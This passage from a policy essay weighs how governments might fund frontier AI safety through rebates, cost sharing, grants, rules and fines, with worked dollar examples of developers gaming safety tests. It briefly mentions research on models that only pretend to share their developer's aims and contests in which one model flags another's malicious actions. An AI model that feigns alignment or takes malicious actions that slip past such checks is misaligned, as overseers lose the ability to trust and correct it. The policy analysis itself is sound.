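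Held-back money, like recapture, gives a developer a reason to hide flaws. A developer that hides one loses \$60 million half the time, or \$30 million on average. The government could reduce the loss to \$25 million for a developer that reports a flaw within three days and then fixes it. In effect, the government would pay \$35 million for a prompt report. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar safe harbour, with reduced penalties for companies that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them. They would exclude some serious or bad-faith cases.

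If the discount were so generous that a developer lost nothing by reporting, the developer could prepare only for the test, collect the rebate, confess and keep its \$80 million gain. If reporting led to a \$25 million loss instead, the choices would look like this.

| What the developer does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Builds real safeguards and finds no flaw | \$65 million |
| Builds real safeguards, and finds and reports a flaw one time in ten | \$62.6 million |
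| Prepares only for the test, then reports the flaw | \$57.5 million |
| Prepares only for the test and hides the flaw | \$53 million |

A separate fee for every report would be simpler, but a developer could then earn money by causing small incidents and reporting them.

### Research that nobody can grade yet

Paying for verified outcomes requires a test for those outcomes, and nobody can write one for some of the most important safety work. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, suggest that policymakers first ask whether they can describe the problem, specify a successful solution, and identify the most capable people to do the work. They use AI safety as an example of a problem that a policymaker can describe without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like. Without that specification, the policymaker can't write an enforceable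 contract for the result.

American biofuel policy shows that rewarding a result too early can fail to produce it. A 2007 law required fuel suppliers to blend rising amounts of biofuel, which guaranteed demand for anyone who could make it. Ethanol from corn, a mature technology, met its targets through 2022. Ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants still needed scientific advances, and it fell so far short that the EPA repeatedly lowered the required amounts. Research on whether a model only pretends to share its developer's aims looks more like ethanol from plant fiber than ethanol from corn.

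Up-front funding has other advantages. A university laboratory can't wait five years to be paid, and a reward for the final result gives nothing to the researcher whose published idea made it possible. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, points out that much of the expertise on AI security is in universities and start-ups, which need access to computing power and frontier models. A rebate to a frontier developer would not reach those universities and start-ups.

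This is a good argument for paying for research, but a weaker one for the tax credits that American advocates have proposed. Clancy and colleagues find that a research tax credit is workable in any situation, because the government needs to know so little to offer one. But when the government can describe the problem and name the people best able to work on it, they expect better results from research contracts, joint ventures, and programmes whose managers steer a set of projects. Frontier AI meets these conditions fairly well, since so few companies build the most capable models.

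A subsidy can also displace safety work that somebody else would have done. In Tsoy's economic model, the firms that adapt a provider's model cut their own safety investment to offset whatever the provider adds. A subsidy to the provider therefore makes the final product safer only once those firms have stopped investing altogether.

The choice can differ by type of safety work. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney thinks prizes suit technology for verifying how computer chips are used, because buyers can specify in detail what they need, but doubts that anyone could do the same for alignment. Methods for controlling an untrustworthy model fall in between, since a contest could require one model to flag another's malicious actions at a set level of reliability.

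### A mixture

Most practical advice favours combining the two kinds of funding. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, says innovation needs both, and that paying for results works well when the funder knows what it wants but not who can deliver it. In frontier AI, the funder often knows who can deliver but not what it wants. *Payment by results*, a British framework for officials, suggests tying a smaller share of the money to results when there is little data for a baseline. Webster's literature review, also titled *Payment by results*, reports that many commentators prefer contracts that tie only part of the income to outcomes.

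Oxfam's *Payment by Results*, a blog post on the first decade of such schemes in foreign aid, reports successes only where a results payment formed a small part of a larger project. The Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit that works with governments, argues that paying public services by outcome produces gaming and good-looking data instead of good outcomes. Both draw on fields in which the result is a change in people's lives, which is harder to measure than a filter's performance. Their warning therefore applies more to tests of a model's conduct than to tests of a filter.

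A results payment can be too small to make real safety work worthwhile. In the worked example, where half of the developers who prepare only for the test are caught, preparing only for the test is still the better choice for a developer if the rebate is below \$40 million. An up-front grant does not change this if the developer can collect it either way.

Sharing the developer's costs reduces the rebate needed. If the government reimburses half of what the developer spends on safeguards, real safeguards cost the developer \$15 million and test preparation costs \$5 million. The difference shrinks from \$20 million to \$10 million, so a rebate of just over \$20 million is enough. The government pays about \$34 million on average for real safeguards, compared with \$38 million for the rebate alone, and the developer has less to finance. But cost sharing is as open to safety-washing as the tax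 credits are.

A sensible mixture would therefore have the government reimburse part of the cost of safeguards that assessors can test, pay the rest as a rebate, and use contracts and grants to fund research that nobody can grade. As tests improved, the government could move more of the money into rebates.

### When a rule or a penalty is better

A rule is cheaper than a payment when most recipients would be free riders. If four out of five developers would have built the safeguards anyway, \$100 million rebates to all five cost the government about \$475 million and produce one more set of working safeguards. If the government required the safeguards instead, it would pay only for the audits. In the example, cutting corners saves a developer \$20 million, so if re-tests catch half of the developers that do it, a fine of more than \$40 million makes it unprofitable. A fine is also better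 than a payment in a crowded race, where developers may spend the extra money on speed.

Fines work badly on a company that could move abroad or could not pay. They also come too late for irreversible harm, such as the theft of model weights that would let a criminal build a weapon. For these dangers, a government needs to withhold permission until the developer passes the test, and keep withholding it during the re-tests.

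A rule, like a rebate, needs a measurable result. If assessors can't tell whether a model is safe, a law requiring safe models will produce paperwork but may not improve safety. A government can more easily limit something it can count, such as the computing power used in training. Enforcing that limit would take devices that let outsiders confirm what a data centre is doing, and Delaney suggests promising in advance to buy a set number of them.
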